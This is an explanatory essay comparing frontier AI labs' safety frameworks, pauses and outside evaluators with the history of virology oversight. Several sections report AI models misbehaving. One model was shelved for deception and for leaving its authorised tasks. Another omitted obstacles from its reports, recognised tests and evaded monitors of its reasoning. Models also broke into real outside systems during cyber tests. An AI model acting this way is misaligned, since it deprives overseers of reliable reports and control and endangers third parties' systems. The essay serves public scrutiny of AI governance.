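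In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster. The company reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The definition matters because crossing the threshold can also make an outside review compulsory and bring Anthropic's remaining promises to delay into force.

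### Who decides, and who can change the rules

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Who else has a say | The board and a trust, which must approve some decisions | A board committee that can halt a release | No outside body with a veto |
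| Who can change the framework | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI | Google |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. In most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on the company's risks and then share it with the board and the trust. But if they rely heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. In that case Anthropic also has to explain how its models compare with rivals', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

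This rule is useful because it requires more scrutiny when a company uses the replaceability argument to excuse itself. NIH had no equivalent for virology. But directors of a listed company also have to consider shareholders, and the trust has to rely largely on what Anthropic tells it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also leaves decisions to the company. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before the company can deploy a model widely. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the latest revision overall but calls its new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

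The people who run the tests can change too. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, though the answer affects how much anyone should trust the tests.

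### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

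The company loosened other parts of the framework first. In October 2024 it stopped treating an early level of autonomous ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It also let improvements to a model build up for six months, instead of three, before a full reassessment. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. That May it narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

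Some of these changes were sensible. For instance, Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to test thoroughly. It kept its main promise through all the changes, and still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

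Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is stricter, and Anthropic won't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

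Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company doesn't stop the others, but that was equally true in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before finding out how far keeping it would set it back.

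In its place are two conditional promises to delay, both of which apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

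Neither covers the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic has a close rival with poor safeguards. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to. With several labs only months apart, it would be hard to show that nobody else was close, and even harder to show that every competitor, including those in China, was careful.

OpenAI had already moved in this direction. It can adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). A release by a less careful company can therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own rules.

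For review boards, the share of dangerous work stopped depended on how much officials flagged and how much of that the board refused. A framework that the company can rewrite has a third factor:

**chance the tests detect the danger × chance the company halts × chance the rule still applies**

Suppose that tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and executives would halt 75 percent of those. If there is an even chance that the company will have dropped the rule by the time it is needed, the framework stops 30 percent of dangerous models. A law with the same tests and decisions would stop 60 percent, because the company couldn't repeal it. Anthropic revised its framework eight times in its first three years, including five times between February and July 2026. Not all the revisions weakened it; one in April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

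### What the labs have stopped

The labs have held back a surprising amount in 2026, given how weak their promises are.

| When | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models after the US government raised concerns | OpenAI scheduled the release for 9 July, a few weeks late |
| August | OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model and its largest planned training run of one kind | It launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September |
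| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks | It will decide in January whether to wait longer |

The August pause is the best evidence that a threshold can affect a company's behaviour. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, after a different model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI described further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of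 reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

One safeguard, new monitoring, increased the computing power OpenAI needed by about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra about a month after its first warning. Under the framework, a model that may be Critical needs more safeguards, and once leaders are satisfied with them, work can continue.

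OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. People had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so OpenAI gave up something valuable.

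OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests was more likely to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. According to the model's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI fixed after shelving GPT-6.1.

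By the standards of the virology pauses, this was a delay in which the company changed the product. Such a delay can be worthwhile. Shelving the release also kept a deceptive model away from the public, though it did not address the risks of having trained the model.

Anthropic took longer to slow down. In mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and twelve days after the public statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,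 2026).

Judging by the share price, a short delay may hurt a leading lab less than people assume, though shares can rise for other reasons. Biologists also had little to lose when they stopped voluntarily. Six weeks is well short of the roughly three-month lead that Anthropic's public models have over the best downloadable one. Pausing long enough to lose that lead would be much harder.

### Models that broke out during tests

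Containment failures prompted some of these decisions. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had misbehaved and were not simply misled. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes an incident at Meta in which an outside testing company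 had made the mistake in the setup. Google also confirmed that one of its models had entered real companies' systems.

These cases resemble the 2014 anthrax accident at the CDC, when staff sent live bacteria to less secure laboratories because they believed they had killed them. In both fields, the people in charge were wrong about whether their containment was working. Unlike anthrax, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems may find the one in its own containment, so a setup error that was harmless with an earlier model can be serious with a more capable one.

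Several labs made the same kind of mistake within months, which also suggests that the problem isn't limited to one careless team. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing these mistakes. But calculating a failure rate from known incidents requires the number of tests and some way of knowing how many incidents went unnoticed. The annual count of laboratory releases has the same limitation.

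Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

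Anonymous accounts can't show how widespread these doubts are. Still, employees know things that outsiders don't, and Anthropic's framework gives them some protection. The company must show each risk report, unredacted, to at least 200 of them. They can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These provisions would help an employee warn people about a dangerous model, but executives would still decide what to do about the model.

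### The outsiders now inside the labs

METR has examined how the labs handle risk more extensively than any other outside body. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

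METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with their discussions. So an outside reviewer can affect what the company publishes about its risks, even without power over its models.

Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR published its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough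 to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

This kind of agreement is uncomfortable because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from that version.

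That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Outsider | Access | Can it publish? | Can it stop work? |
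|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | The report and some material withheld from the public | Yes | No |
| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Yes, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Yes, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No |
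| Auditors under the White House accord | Apparently undecided | Apparently undecided | No; the accord is voluntary |

Comparing the labs' evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order it to change how it operates. An AI lab invited its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. The evaluators' power comes mainly from publication, so their right to publish without the lab's approval matters a lot. It also gives them one advantage over the P3CO group, which worked in secret and never looked for projects that NIH hadn't sent it.

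METR works at both companies, which helps it compare them. But it also means that much of the public's knowledge of the strongest unreleased models depends on one small organisation.

The US government has started to make similar demands. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that they have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company that wants an easy audit will be able to choose its auditor before those standards are settled.

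### How the AI rules compare with virology's

The answers below are for the AI rules and use the same four tests as for laboratory rules, with one change. One of those tests was whether a rule applies regardless of who funds the work. Frontier labs raise their own money, so for them the test is whether a rule applies to a lab that never agreed to it.

| In virology | Closest AI counterpart | Applies without the lab's agreement? | Can an outsider inspect? | Must failures be reported? | Does a breach cost something? |
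|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | A lab delays its own model | No | Only by invitation | No | Reputation |
| Funding pause | None | – | – | – | – |
| Review board | A lab's internal approval process, with outside reviewers | No | Yes, on terms the lab accepts | Within the company | Reputation |
| Advisory biosafety manual | The White House accord | No | By auditors the lab hires | Apparently undecided | Reputation |
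| Statutory inspection | California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | Yes, for the developers they cover | Not under SB 53; EU officials can evaluate a model | Yes, serious incidents | Yes, fines |

Only the laws in the last row pass the first test. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Texas A&M paid the same amount in 2008 for failing to report infections properly, but $1 million is a very small sum for Anthropic, which had just raised more than $81 billion. The European Union's fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global revenue, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe. This power to restrict sales is closer to the power to suspend a laboratory, though it mainly affects models a company wants to sell there.

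A law that enforces a company's own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this by keeping their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious policies, which stay voluntary. Anthropic covers requirements such as SB 53's in its own compliance framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's law, among others. This separation may let the companies aim higher than the law requires, but a court might not enforce the promises that attract the most public attention.

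The US government has influenced releases without such a law. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models weeks late because officials had raised cybersecurity concerns. Companies have good reasons to keep a government happy, but informal pressure depends on who is in office, and outsiders cannot check whether officials asked for the right things.

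### Private money and measurable failures

The biggest difference from virology is who provides the money. NIH could halt 11 projects in 2014 by not paying for them, but no single agency or investor pays for all frontier AI, so nobody can stop it that way. A lab that lost one investor could probably find another, and a company that sells its models can pay for the next one out of revenue. A government could restrict something every lab needs, such as advanced chips, but it would need legal authority over private trade, while NIH needed only control of its own budget.

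That removes the tool that worked best in virology once researchers wanted to resume. It also removes a weaker protection, which was that grantees had to tell their funder what they were doing. For AI, a law would have to replace both.

AI labs have an advantage over virologists in measuring risk, because they can run the same model through thousands of tests and count how often it deceives, cheats or exceeds its instructions. Virologists can't repeatedly release a virus to see how often it starts a pandemic, and Gryphon's analysts had to borrow rates of human error from other industries. Chen and colleagues counted how often their AI agents cheated, which gave them a more precise figure than anyone has for accidents in flu laboratories. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results like these.

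But a model that scores well on tests can still fail many times in use. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.03 percent of the time, according to the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. If people gave it 100 million tasks a day, it could fail 30,000 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A virus can't recognise a laboratory, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, more tests won't reveal the difference. The most serious failures, such as a model sabotaging safety research, may happen once and never in a test. AI researchers have no more of an accident record for those failures than virologists have for pandemics.

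Containment also differs, because a lab can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can switch off a virus that has started to spread. The lab loses that advantage if someone steals the model, the model copies itself elsewhere, or the lab lets people download it.

### Which lessons carry over

AI labs could easily repeat some of virology's mistakes. The P3CO group saw only four projects, largely because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided which projects to refer to it. An AI lab similarly decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators who can look at any model, including one the lab considers harmless, would address this problem better than a stricter committee that waits for the lab to send it cases.

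Compulsory reporting, which in virology gets exposed laboratory workers treated sooner, should also work for AI labs. If every lab had to report a containment failure within days, others could check their own test setups for the same mistake. That would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed similar incidents one after another.

Lists of dangerous agents and banned experiments are harder to apply to AI. Regulators can name anthrax because it will be much the same next year, but they can't name models that haven't been built yet. A general-purpose model also acquires dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Rules for AI therefore have to refer to what a model can do or how well its developer controls it, which makes them harder to write and more open to dispute.

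Virologists' experience with voluntary pauses offers only limited encouragement. The recombinant DNA pause worked because few laboratories could use the technique and they all stopped together. In September 2026 Sam Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival labs, though agreement looked difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The AI labs have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and some are in countries that see each other as rivals.

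Leaders of both companies now say they want rules that would bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He thinks AI development should slow down, but still considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing the point, that careful work will make AI turn out well. The draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress is another reason to read the details of any law a lab proposes.

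OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day Anthropic announced its delay, calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. None of the virology pauses with an end condition required as much. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

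Anthropic's delay has the same gap, because Anthropic itself judges when it has made enough progress to proceed. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The influenza researchers also decided for themselves when they had done enough to resume.
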